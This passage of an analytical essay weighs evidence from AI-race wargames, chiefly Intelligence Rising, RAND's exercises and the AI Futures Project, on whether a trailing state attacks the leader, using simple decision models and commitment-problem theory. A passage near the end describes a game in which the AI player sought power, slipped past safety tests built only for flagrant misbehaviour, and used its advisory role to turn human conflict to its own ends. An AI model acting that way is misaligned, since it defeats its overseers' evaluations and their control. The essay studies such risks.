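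The explanation fits some endgames better than others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues apply it to states that are not allied with the leader, and they consider an agreement on autonomy critical if a single RTAI system comes to dominate. In their games, more than one team often finished RTAI on the final turn. A trailing side that expects to have its own system by then has less reason to fear the leader's system.

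### Three fears behind one word

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call RTAI a possible "existential threat" to particular states, and in the next sentence they use "existential" for a risk to humanity. Patell and Guest distinguish these two meanings. The games also involved the fear of living permanently under a rival's values. A trailing government may have all of these fears, and easing one may not ease the others.

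The most direct fear is that the leading country will conquer the country that is behind or overthrow its government. A ruling party may see losing power as the end of its existence, even if the country and its people survive. A promise not to interfere would address this fear if the government could trust it.

The fear about values is harder to address, because a rival can spread its values without invading anyone. In the games, RTAI promoted Chinese values when China won and Western values when the United States won. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect an aligned Chinese system to follow many of the Chinese government's principles, such as censorship and oversight of individual citizens. If European schools and ministries came to depend on such a system, Europeans would lose much of what they wanted to protect, even if China kept a promise never to attack Europe. They would need the right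 to build their own system, or a say in how the shared one behaves.

Extinction is a different kind of danger, because it doesn't depend on what the leader intends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, separate it from the older dangers of war and of a rival pulling ahead. They argue that a state with a decisive advantage could come to rule an international order that now has no ruler, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might rule it instead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also list war between great powers and loss of control as separate risks of a race. If the leader can't control its system, it can't keep a promise about what the system will do. The remedies for this danger are safety research, testing and delay.

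An attack reduces the risk of extinction only if it makes it less likely that anyone deploys an unsafe system, so it achieves little if the attacker then rushes to deploy its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of firms racing to AGI, helps explain why fear of a catastrophe may not stop a race. If the catastrophe would harm every player equally, and a player expects the same risk whether it races or waits, the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision, which then depends only on the prize for coming first.

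The remedies can also work against each other. If every major state has the right to build its own RTAI, none has to live with a rival's values, but more systems could go wrong.

### When attacking looks better than waiting

A small model can show how a trailing government might weigh these beliefs. The model and its numbers are only an illustration, and the facilitators did not use them. It has four quantities:

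- *q* is the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage.
- *d* is the chance that the leader then ends the other state's autonomy.
- *a* is the chance that an attack stops the leader.
- *c* is the cost of the war to the attacker, as a share of everything it values.

In the model, losing autonomy is equivalent to losing everything. If the trailing side waits, its expected loss is *q* × *d*. If it attacks, it certainly loses *c*, and with probability 1 − *a* the attack fails and it still faces the same expected loss. Attacking is therefore better when *a* × *q* × *d* is greater than *c*.

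Suppose that an attack has an even chance of working, that the leader has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that the trailing side believes there is a 60% chance that the leader would abuse it. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15, so the trailing side would accept losing up to 15% of everything it values in a war. The table shows how the threshold changes with its beliefs, keeping *a* at 0.5.

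| What the trailing side believes | *q* | *d* if it waits | *d* if its attack fails | Attack if the war costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| It trusts a guarantee | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| A failed attack makes the leader vengeful | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| It trusts a guarantee, but an attack cancels it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Never attack |
| It doubts that RTAI brings a decisive advantage | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

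A trusted guarantee lowers the threshold to a sixth of what it was, but this may not protect the leader from every kind of attack. If the attacker would lose 0.10 by launching a missile strike and only 0.02 by hacking, the guarantee rules out the missile strike but not the hacking.

Fear of revenge halves the original threshold. The trailing side loses 0.30 on average by waiting and *c* plus 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.225, by attacking, so attacking is better only if *c*, the loss from the war itself, is less than 0.075. The threat of revenge deters best when combined with a guarantee, because the trailing side then has something to lose by attacking. If the trailing government is already certain the leader will crush it (*d* = 1), the threat has no effect, and the threshold is 0.25 whether or not the leader is vengeful.

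A guarantee also does not reduce the fear of extinction. Suppose the trailing side trusts the guarantee but sees a 10% chance that the leader's system will kill everyone, and would not build such a system itself. Its threshold rises from 0.025 to about 0.07, and only better evidence that the system is safe would lower it again.

No government would know these numbers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides may disagree about who is ahead and what the lead is worth. This uncertainty could make war more likely, but Patell and Guest think it could also make an attack easier to prevent. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. A little reassurance from the United States might then be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

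The other two quantities can also be disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to sabotage a rival's project isn't credible because neither country could do much without nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, *a* is small unless the attacker accepts a very large *c*. The model also assumes that a successful attack stops the leader permanently. An attack that only delays RTAI by two years is worth less, unless the trailing side can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

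### Why the winner's promise may not be believable

The facilitators' main remedy is an autonomy guarantee, and their main worry about it is that the winner might break its word. They ask what would stop China, if it built RTAI first, from breaking an earlier promise to let Western states develop their own, perhaps with some restrictions.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The classic account, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), begins with a puzzle. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each state would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state can then expect 50 points from war and the weaker one 30, so a peaceful split of 65 to 35 would leave both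 better off.

Now suppose that the stronger state's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. After that, the weaker state's losses from the fighting would cancel out whatever it could expect to win, so its rival can demand almost everything. The weaker state would accept a permanent 35 points. Its rival would also prefer that deal to a war today, but once it has grown stronger, nobody can make it keep the deal. The weaker state foresees this and fights while it still has something to gain. In Fearon's model, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize for now, and even that may not make up for what it will take later.

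Fearon assumes that each state understands the other's motives perfectly and that both want to avoid the costs of war, so neither better communication nor proof that the rising state is peaceful today would solve the problem. In his example from 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon does not think this problem alone caused the First World War, though it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

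His theory also shows that a state can have reason to attack without fearing for its existence. The declining state attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept". Under that peace it might lose influence, trade or territory but remain independent. By itself, then, an attack on the leader in a game is weak evidence that the attackers feared the end of their state.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. In his model of preventive war, the declining state weighs what it gains by fighting now rather than later against what the war would destroy. If the war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better by fighting once its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would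 destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to make fighting the better choice.

That last result seems reassuring about nuclear war, but it depends on Powell's assumption that a later war would be just as destructive, which gives even a much stronger state a reason to settle for less than everything. RTAI might overturn that assumption, because a leader with a decisive advantage might be able to win later with almost no destruction. Suppose that two states are evenly matched today and that a war now would destroy half of what is at stake, while a later conquest would destroy nothing. A state then does better by fighting now if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

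In Intelligence Rising, the shift in power is about as sudden as it can be, because a team goes from having no RTAI to having it in one turn. If real AI gave its owner power more gradually, the others would have more chances to renegotiate as the balance changed.

States usually keep promises partly because they will need each other again. A country that breaks a treaty can expect worse trade and fewer allies. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and points out that such penalties would not restrain a state with a decisive advantage. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

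### How a leader might bind itself

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States, as the likely leader, could make a promise of restraint believable. Spending money now to show goodwill would not help, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack, and would be just as willing to pay. Public promises are also weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited.

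The leader would do better to risk something that it loses only if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it trampled another state, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a leader with RTAI might be rich enough to do without the chips or strong enough to take them back. To take them back, it would have to act against its victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking the victim alone.

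A more ambitious idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers could write this rule into a model specification, the document that sets out how they want a system to behave. Other states would then have to check that the system does refuse, and that the United States has no secret system without this limit. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the limit. Here too, easing the fear of conquest could increase the risk of extinction. Patell and Guest warn that these restrictions could make AI less safe, since developers may need to change a system's goals to prevent an accident.

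They conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, though several together might be. Making a believable promise is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. It is easier if other states are unsure, or if they expect to catch up. The promise then has to last only until the balance of power changes again.

The leader could give away some of its new strength instead of promising not to use it. Fearon mentions that European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. Similarly, in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms are no longer under pressure to race regardless of the consequences if the winner shares a large enough part of the prize. A state could share the AI system itself or the wealth it produces, but sharing the system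 would also spread any dangers it carries.

Such deals may be easier to make early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a deal in which the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would win, and install automated systems to monitor and enforce it. Each gives up the chance of taking everything in order to protect itself from being left with nothing. In Intelligence Rising, the talks often came in the endgame, when players could see who was ahead and the leader had much less reason to accept such a deal.

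### What the facilitators would accept

Gruetzemacher and colleagues live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Yet over years of running the game, they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement ensures the autonomy of Western states. They argue that if the West lost the race but kept its autonomy and values, the result would be far better than a global catastrophe.

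They do not claim that a Chinese victory would be as good as a Western one. Their view also partly reflects how players portrayed China, usually as a careful developer of AI. A reader who expects the real Chinese government to be less careful, or less likely to keep its word, could accept everything they report from the games and still reject their conclusion.

The guarantee they want would protect both democratic and non-democratic governments. Each side would have to let a form of government it opposes survive indefinitely, which they admit leaders often find difficult. They think states would need to cooperate on the technical measures that make the agreement binding, and inspect one another's AI development to check that those measures are in place. No states have ever cooperated so closely on such sensitive national security technology.

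Gruetzemacher and colleagues raise further objections themselves. Russia is trying to annex parts of other states, so a promise to respect everyone's autonomy would require it to give up what it is fighting for. China's claim to Taiwan creates a similar problem, as does the conflict between North and South Korea. They do not know whether the dangers of AI would make these disputes any easier to settle. Taiwan would be especially hard to leave for later, because the guarantee would either cover the island and require China to give up a claim it considers vital, or exclude it and make the great powers safer while leaving Taiwan exposed.

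It is also unclear how much autonomy would be enough. If China won, it might not let Western states build RTAI independently. They would then have to use Chinese systems, perhaps without some of the capabilities they want. The same could happen to China if the Americans won. Each government could claim to have respected the other's autonomy while disagreeing about what the word meant, so a vague guarantee might do little to lower *d* for the trailing side.

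### The players' motives

The facilitators give a plausible reason for a trailing side to attack, but they do not report measuring how afraid players were when they attacked. After each game, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been. The themes the paper names include agreements, military actions or threats, espionage and competition for researchers, all of which describe teams' actions rather than their motives.

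The facilitators heard players negotiate and talked to them afterwards, so they may well have had good grounds for their interpretation. But the same attack could have had other motives. A team might have wanted to steal the system, to stop a careless rival from causing an accident, or to see what would happen.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that the danger of escalation rises greatly without an agreement on autonomy, but they do not compare the number of attacks in games with and without one. Such a comparison would be useful even without knowing what players felt. If teams attacked just as often when they had a guarantee they trusted, fear for their state's autonomy could hardly be the main reason.

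The rules make the motive even harder to identify. Safe RTAI was one way to win, so a player who treated the game as zero-sum had a reason to attack at the same moment as a player imagining a government about to lose its country.

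## What other exercises found when one side fell behind

Players in Intelligence Rising could attack a rival, but nobody systematically recorded what they believed when they did. RAND's exercises, by contrast, ask participants to spend two hours explaining what they would do about a Chinese AI programme and why, but participants can only give advice. The AI Futures Project's exercise is closer to Intelligence Rising because its players act and then deal with the consequences.

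### Two Moonshots: officials who fear falling behind

RAND models its games on a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The participants work out what the crisis means for the United States, consider courses of action their staffs prepared, and recommend one to the president. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven counts more than 1,400 player hours over the first 52 runs, or about 13 people per two-hour session.

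Predd, Chessen and Smith ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, the committee first hears from American intelligence about China's $200 billion, 12-month programme to reach AGI. In the second turn, a leading American AI company reports that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

So the Americans are never clearly behind. At first they know only that China intends to win within a year, not whether it is ahead or whether the money will be enough. By the second turn their own side may already have won. A trailing team in the endgame of Intelligence Rising knows much more, because it can see on the technology tree what its rival still has to finish.

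The participants spent much of their time deciding whether to believe what they had heard. China's timetable depended on technical assumptions that the participants had to judge for themselves. The American company wanted help, so it had an interest in being believed. Axios reported that companies in Intelligence Rising stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. If real companies behave the same way, officials have some reason to be wary of their claims.

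Much of the advice was about going faster. Participants looked for bottlenecks slowing American companies, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. None of these measures requires acting against China, although Chinese officials who learned of them might well speed up their own programme.

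Participants disagreed about how much further to go, depending on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. They more seriously considered options that would help American AI but could undermine "strategic and crisis stability" with China (roughly, conditions in which neither side feels pressure to strike first). Those who worried more about losing to China than about a threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate their own. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

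This fits the facilitators' explanation of attacks in Intelligence Rising, which depends on the trailing side believing in a decisive advantage. It also fits the simple model in which a state attacks if its losses from the war would be less than *a* × *q* × *d*. Suppose two committee members have read the same intelligence report and have the same attitude to risk. They agree that an attack has a 50% chance of working (*a* = 0.5), and that a dominant China would be 60% likely to end American autonomy (*d* = 0.6). One thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI would make China dominant (*q* = 0.2), and the other thinks the chance is 80% (*q* = 0.8). The first should accept a war that means losing up to 6% of everything the country values, and the second up to 24%.

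But we can't tell from the games whether the belief causes the advice. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may find it easier to believe that China would keep any lead it gained. The participants also formed these beliefs themselves, so those who believed in a lasting advantage may have differed from the others in other ways, such as their profession or their view of the Chinese government.

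"More aggressive" is also a broad term that could mean export controls, sabotage or something worse. Participants know that nobody will carry out what they recommend, and there is no Chinese team to retaliate or to offer a deal that might make the measure unnecessary. Some will therefore be bolder than they would be in office. Others will be more cautious than the players of a competitive game, because they are trying to sound like responsible officials in front of their peers.

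### When concern about safety leads to talks

In Intelligence Rising, fear that American companies were being careless about safety was one reason for the Chinese team to attack them. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, participants who emphasised safety recommended cooperation.

The timing may explain some of this. China's programme has a year left when the committee first meets, so there is time to talk. A Chinese team that sees two American companies about to deploy untested systems has only one turn left. The same fear could lead a government to propose talks when it has a year to act and to launch missiles when it has almost no time left.

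A government's options also depend on who owns the dangerous project. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, the system that might go wrong belongs to an American company, and American officials have ways to restrain it without going to war. The Chinese team in Intelligence Rising has no such authority over Alphabet or Microsoft. If Washington won't restrain them, China must persuade Washington, accept the risk or attack.

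Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. A system that matches a good human researcher may take months or years to change the balance of power, while one that can quickly design something far better than itself may leave almost no time. Predd and colleagues found that the more aggressive responses would have required officials to bypass the government's traditional processes. This is worrying because those processes give people a chance to point out that the intelligence is weak or that the company is exaggerating. If officials were wrong about a first-mover advantage, fewer people would be able to correct them.

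Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, and what a country could gain in the long run from using AGI. A lead that a rival can close in six months hardly justifies a war. The assessment could prevent an attack, but it could also encourage one if analysts concluded that the lead would be permanent.

### Cyber Surprise: behind, with the rival's system already in use

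In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, the Americans are more clearly behind because China fields a superior AI for cyber operations. RAND reported in March 2026 that participants in the six runs favoured acquiring or disrupting that AI.

These two responses correspond to theft and sabotage. A country that steals the system can catch up and can study it to learn how to defend itself. Sabotage weakens China while the Americans catch up, but it doesn't give them a system of their own. A government might want to do both, though each could interfere with the other. For example, an intelligence service that has secretly gained access to a Chinese network may lose that access as soon as someone uses it for sabotage.

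The timing differs from that of an endgame attack in Intelligence Rising because China already has the system. The Americans can no longer prevent its deployment, only limit what China gains from it. A cyber AI also falls well short of RTAI, and states have often lived with being behind in one military technology. If participants wanted to take or disrupt even this system, a state may consider sabotage without fearing for its existence. As in Two Moonshots, though, the participants were only recommending action.

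### The AI Futures Project: theft before the game begins

The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 players choose their own actions. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The version on the project's website begins in April 2027. China is close behind and is already running a stolen copy of the American company's programming AI, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

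China is therefore only slightly behind, and it has already committed the kind of theft that trailing teams in Intelligence Rising often attempted late in the game. The designers wrote this theft into the scenario because they think no AI company is likely to have good enough security to stop China in the near future. The players did not choose it, so it is not evidence of what people do when they are losing.

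The players' next moves vary widely. The AI Futures Project reports that its games always include cyberattacks and sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and that a few of the more than 30 games have escalated to a third world war. If "a few" means three or four, that is roughly one game in ten. The project doesn't report which side launched the cyberattacks, so some may have been the leader trying to slow China down. An American team that knows China has stolen its weights has a reason to sabotage the Chinese copy.

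Most of the AI Futures games end with somebody developing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. So the attacks usually didn't stop the race, although they may have delayed it or changed who won. This suggests that a government that is behind should not expect too much from sabotage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no comparable result for Intelligence Rising.

The project chose April 2027 partly because it is the last point in its scenario that it considers close to a robust prediction. It also thinks that major governments will consider extreme moves after that date and are unlikely to intervene much before it. Because the games start when the designers expect trouble, a high rate of attacks in them is evidence about what happens once a crisis has developed. A real race might take a long time to reach that crisis, or might never reach it.

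The scenario and the games are not independent either. More than a dozen earlier exercises informed the writing of AI 2027, and the published exercise starts from a point in that scenario. Players in the earlier sessions may therefore have helped shape the situation that later players faced. If later games resemble the scenario, they confirm it less strongly than if someone else had invented the starting position.

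### Shorter turns, and a player for the AI

In the session that Adler describes, each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. An Intelligence Rising turn takes about as long to play but covers two years. A government that can act every three months gets eight moves in those two years instead of one, so it can protest, impose sanctions and threaten before it uses force. Cyberattacks still occurred in every AI Futures game, so long turns alone are less likely to explain the sabotage in Intelligence Rising.

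Long turns may still explain some of the physical attacks in the AI Futures games, but those games also simulate a much faster race. If superintelligence is nine months away, three-month rounds give a trailing government only about three chances to act, and it will want to use the last one before the leader finishes.

Another difference is that a person plays the AI in Adler's game. In Intelligence Rising, the danger that a system escapes control depends on safety research and a dice roll. Adler played the AI, while others played the American president, the chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. He had his own plans and became more capable each round. A government that bombs data centres in such a game threatens the AI as well as the rival state, and the AI's player can try to prevent the attack or encourage the two governments to fight.

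The project has since moved the starting point. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a version that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The session proceeds month by month, and the company's leadership and its safety team are separate roles. The two could therefore end up in a dispute, which a trailing state might hope to exploit.

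Other organisers have built on the exercise, including for a game about AGI and animal welfare that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and shocks to food security repeatedly overrode the players' efforts. Mass mobilisation struggled under political crackdowns, and governments worried more about public unrest because of the risk of war. The organisers wanted to test campaigning strategies under "geopolitical stress", so conflict was part of the test, and the result doesn't show that great-power conflict takes over these games even when the players care about something else.

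### A careful China that could not get a deal

The most informative single game about a trailing side may be one in which the AI Futures Project's organisers made the Chinese government highly competent and very worried about AI. This government regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. Most of the other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. One participant had earlier played a version in which the American government was the competent and worried one. The contrast between the two games is striking, but it rests on one person's experience of two sessions.

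In one game, the Americans wanted a pause and led an international agreement to stop AI development for as long as possible, and humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but it could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. In another game, China wanted a pause but had less computing power and international influence to press for one. It failed to get the pause, and the AIs won easily.

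The participant also said that the American government expected to win the race if talks failed, at some risk of losing control of the AI. China expected to lose, so it would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. But if China proposes the agreement, it has very little to offer an American government that is ahead and isn't worried.

This example uses invented numbers. The whole future is worth 1 to whichever state controls it, and 0 if the AI takes over. A pause gives a 95% chance of safe AI, and the two states agree in advance on how to divide the benefits.

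| How the American leaders see the race | Value of racing to them | Smallest share they would accept in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of an AI takeover | 1 | No deal is good enough |
| 20% risk of an AI takeover | 0.80 | 84% |
| 50% risk of an AI takeover | 0.50 | 53% |

If the American leaders see no risk in going ahead, they should refuse a pause even if China offers them everything, because they think pausing would only add a 5% chance of disaster. If they see a 20% risk, a deal is possible, but China gets at most 16% of what is at stake. China would do much better by convincing them that the risk is 50%, because it could then ask for almost half.

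China could also try to make racing less attractive by threatening to attack. Suppose the Americans see no risk from AI but believe that a Chinese attack would halve their chance of finishing. Racing is then worth 0.5 to them, even before they count the damage from a war, so they should accept a deal that gives them a little over half of the benefits. A trailing side with nothing to offer can therefore still make threats, which may be one reason such sides turn to force. But the threat has to be believable, and if the leader ignores it, the trailing side must fight or give in.

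An organiser of the game thought China could have been bolder, chiefly by pushing harder for a deal early on. But China was in a bad position. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, and the United States had far more computing power. At one point, a single American company's data centres held more than half of all the AIs in the world. China could be ahead in safety research, spend everything it had on closing the gap in computing power, and still be unable to change what the Americans did.

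### Missiles that made Taiwan more valuable

In that game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. The participant's account doesn't identify the attacker, so it is unclear whether the trailing side was responsible. The loss suddenly made Taiwan much more important, because most new computing power came from there.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add 4 units a month, or 4% of the total. If missiles destroy 80 units, a month's production becomes 20% of what is left, and whoever controls the factories can match all the surviving data centres in five months. A state that bombs its rival's computers to end the AI race may therefore start a race to control Taiwan. If that state was short of chips before, it may now have a better chance of catching up by seizing the factories than it ever had through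 research.

The strikes did not save the humans in this game. The AI sought power within some ethical limits. American companies missed this because their safety tests mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would not have engaged in anyway. The participant thought an AI could in effect take over by persuasion quite early, before it was superhumanly persuasive. Once AIs are capable enough, everybody with strategic influence needs AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs could use any conflict between people to advance their own aims.

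That gives a trailing government a reason for restraint that hardly exists under the rules of Intelligence Rising. If both governments take advice from AIs that benefit when they fight, attacking the rival could help the AIs more than either state. The participant was unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game, where the AI's player and the facilitator largely decide how persuasive it is.

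### How the exercises compare

| Exercise | Who was behind | What they knew | What they chose | Was force used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Either bloc | A rival was close to RTAI | Theft, sabotage or attack in "quite a few" games; sometimes talks | Yes, and nuclear weapons in a few games |
| Two Moonshots | The United States, possibly | China planned to reach AGI in 12 months; then an American company claimed it | Advice ranging from countering China to an understanding with it | No; players only advised |
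| Cyber Surprise | The United States | China had a superior cyber AI | Advice to acquire or disrupt it | No; players only advised |
| AI Futures Project, usual version | China, narrowly | An American company had a superhuman programmer, and China had a copy | Cyberattacks in every game, by unspecified sides | Yes; Taiwan sometimes invaded, world war in a few games |
| AI Futures Project, careful China | China, by a wide margin in computing power | Superintelligence was about nine months away | Proposed a pause and failed to get it | Yes; missiles hit data centres, attacker unspecified |

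The exercises' results are most consistent on cyber operations. Players launch them in every AI Futures game, theft is among the most common events in Intelligence Rising, and RAND's participants favour taking or disrupting a superior Chinese system even when playing cautious officials. Different organisations ran these exercises under different rules, and one exercise has no victory conditions that reward players for stopping a rival. A real government that was losing an AI race would very likely at least consider theft or sabotage.

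The stronger claim, that the side about to lose goes to war, has much less support. Some of the AI Futures Project's games have included invasions and world wars, but the project doesn't say that the trailing side started them. RAND's participants recommended more aggressive measures when they believed in a first-mover advantage, which fits the claim, but they never had to order those measures.

The AI Futures results also suggest that sabotage usually stays below the level of a world war. If all 30 games had cyberattacks and three or four became world wars, then about nine in ten had cyberattacks without a world war. Those games could include smaller wars, because a missile strike on data centres that went no further would count as neither a cyberattack nor a world war. The game with the careful China shows that such strikes happen. Still, the results should somewhat reassure readers who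 came away from Intelligence Rising expecting a late cyber operation to lead almost automatically to general war.

The exercises are harder to compare on whether the trailing side has the means to act. In Intelligence Rising, a state that is behind in AI is often ahead in cyber power, and even a weak attacker may get a lucky roll. The careful China had less computing power and international influence than the United States, and it had only a few months to act. A weaker state should be less confident that an attack will work, which is a reason not to try. But it also has less to bargain with and more to fear from losing, so it might attack at worse odds than a stronger state would accept. The careful China tried diplomacy, but we can't tell from one game how many other teams in its position would have done the same.

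## How much the games prove

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their three facilitators what decision-makers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their own views. The claim that the losing side attacks is one answer to the second question, and the researchers did not set out to count attacks. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises sponsors that broad, open questions are likely to produce areas for future analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. The questions put to the facilitators were broad, so the claim is best read as a lead for further research.

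### Three memories and 17 forms

Facilitators filled in the organisers' form for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client, and the rest of the evidence comes from memory.

Alexander Saeri, a co-author who was not a facilitator, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of the forms from their own games. Each then wrote a list of answers alone, and Saeri led a session to group and discuss them. Writing the lists separately prevents a confident speaker from deciding what the other two remember. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues published only the merged results, so a reader can't tell whether all three facilitators had listed attacks by the losing side, or one had and the others agreed.

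In 33 of the 43 games, the paper's appendix lists only one of the three facilitators as in charge, so the other two did not see what that person remembers. By the last game, in July 2024, 28 of the games were at least a year and a half old. After that long, a game that ended in missile strikes is easier to recall than one in which the losing side gave up quietly, which could make attacks seem more common than they were.

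### What the missing forms could hide

The paper gives no count of attacks, even for the 17 games with forms. Suppose, for illustration, that the trailing side attacked in 6 of those 17 games. It could have attacked in none of the other 26, all of them, or any number in between, so the total could be anywhere from 6 to 32 of the 43 games, or 14% to 74%.

The total would be about 15 if the 17 games were typical, which assumes that facilitators were equally likely to fill in the form after every kind of game. They may have been more likely to fill it in after a dramatic ending, or less likely because the session had overrun and left them no time.

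| Assumption about the 26 games without a form | Games with an attack, out of 43 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None had an attack | 6 | 14% |
| Facilitators were twice as likely to fill in a form after an attack | 9 | 21% |
| Attacks made no difference to whether they filled it in | 15 | 35% |
| Facilitators were half as likely to fill in a form after an attack | 22 | 52% |
| All of them had an attack | 32 | 74% |

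The facilitators' wording makes the bottom rows less likely. They use "most games" for other events, so they would probably have used it here if more than half the games had included such an attack. The client reports may also cover some of the 26 games that have no form. If they cover 11 games and none of those has a form, only 15 games lack a written record, but if all 11 have forms, 26 still do.

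The organisers could settle much of this by publishing what the 17 forms contain. The form's ranking of "military actions or threats" puts threats and attacks together and doesn't identify the attacker, but the written accounts might make both clear. They might also show in how many games a trailing side saw that the leader was about to finish. If that happened in only 8 of the 17 games, then 6 attacks would mean that trailing sides attacked in 75% of the games where they had the opportunity, compared with 35% of all games.

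### The same people in every role

The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper. They also shared lessons between games. If one of them noticed in 2021 that losing teams tended to attack, the others may have been watching for it in 2022. Their agreement in 2024 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the facilitators' double role pushes stories in particular directions "both explicitly and implicitly".

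Adjudicators can bias a game without acting in bad faith. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that they often work under time pressure with teaching and research goals of their own, and that they sometimes push a game where they want it to go without acknowledging their "thumb on the scale". Intelligence Rising has such a teaching goal, as one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

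Robert Rubel, who chaired the war-gaming department of the US Naval War College, saw how this can produce a false finding. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a large game that the college ran in 2000, which started on the brink of war. A few experts working for the game's directors played the national leadership. Under pressure from the directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which let the military players strike first and win a crushing victory. The verdict afterwards was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the political decisions were too unrealistic to support that verdict.

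Intelligence Rising also makes it easy to go to war. Two or three people can decide on it within half an hour, and no separate team plays the allies or legislators who might object.

Rubel separates games that follow fixed rules from games in which umpires judge the results. He thinks umpired games can reveal relationships and flaws in plans but can't show "who would win". Intelligence Rising mixes the two, since dice and scores determine part of an action's result and the facilitator decides the rest. The players decide for themselves whether to attack, so their choices are better evidence than the consequences. When the facilitators report that military conflict never improved an endgame, they are partly reporting their own rulings about what a war does to data centres and safety research.

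The facilitators' growing concern about real conflict needs the same care. Perla and McGrady (2011), two experienced designers of military games, think that games work by getting people to internalise what they experience, for good or ill. The facilitators saw more of these endings than any player did. That may have taught them something true about AI races, but it could also have made a vivid story seem more likely than it is. Either way, their concern comes from the same 43 games, so treating it as further evidence would count those games twice.

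### The games they left out

None of the 43 games used the 2023 policy tree. Fifteen of them date from 2023 or 2024, so the old and new versions must have run side by side for a while. Excluding the new version is reasonable, because games with different rules are harder to compare.

Still, those games could have been a useful check, because a team given a worked-out policy may be less inclined to attack. If attacks were rarer in those games, well-informed players resort to force less often than the 43 games suggest. If attacks were just as common, the organisers' claim would be stronger, because it would have held under different rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many games they excluded or how those games ended.

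### Who played

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, 7 in the United States, 6 elsewhere in Europe and 1 in Singapore. The other 8 were online. None took place in China, and the paper lists no government among the clients. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and are often worried about AI.

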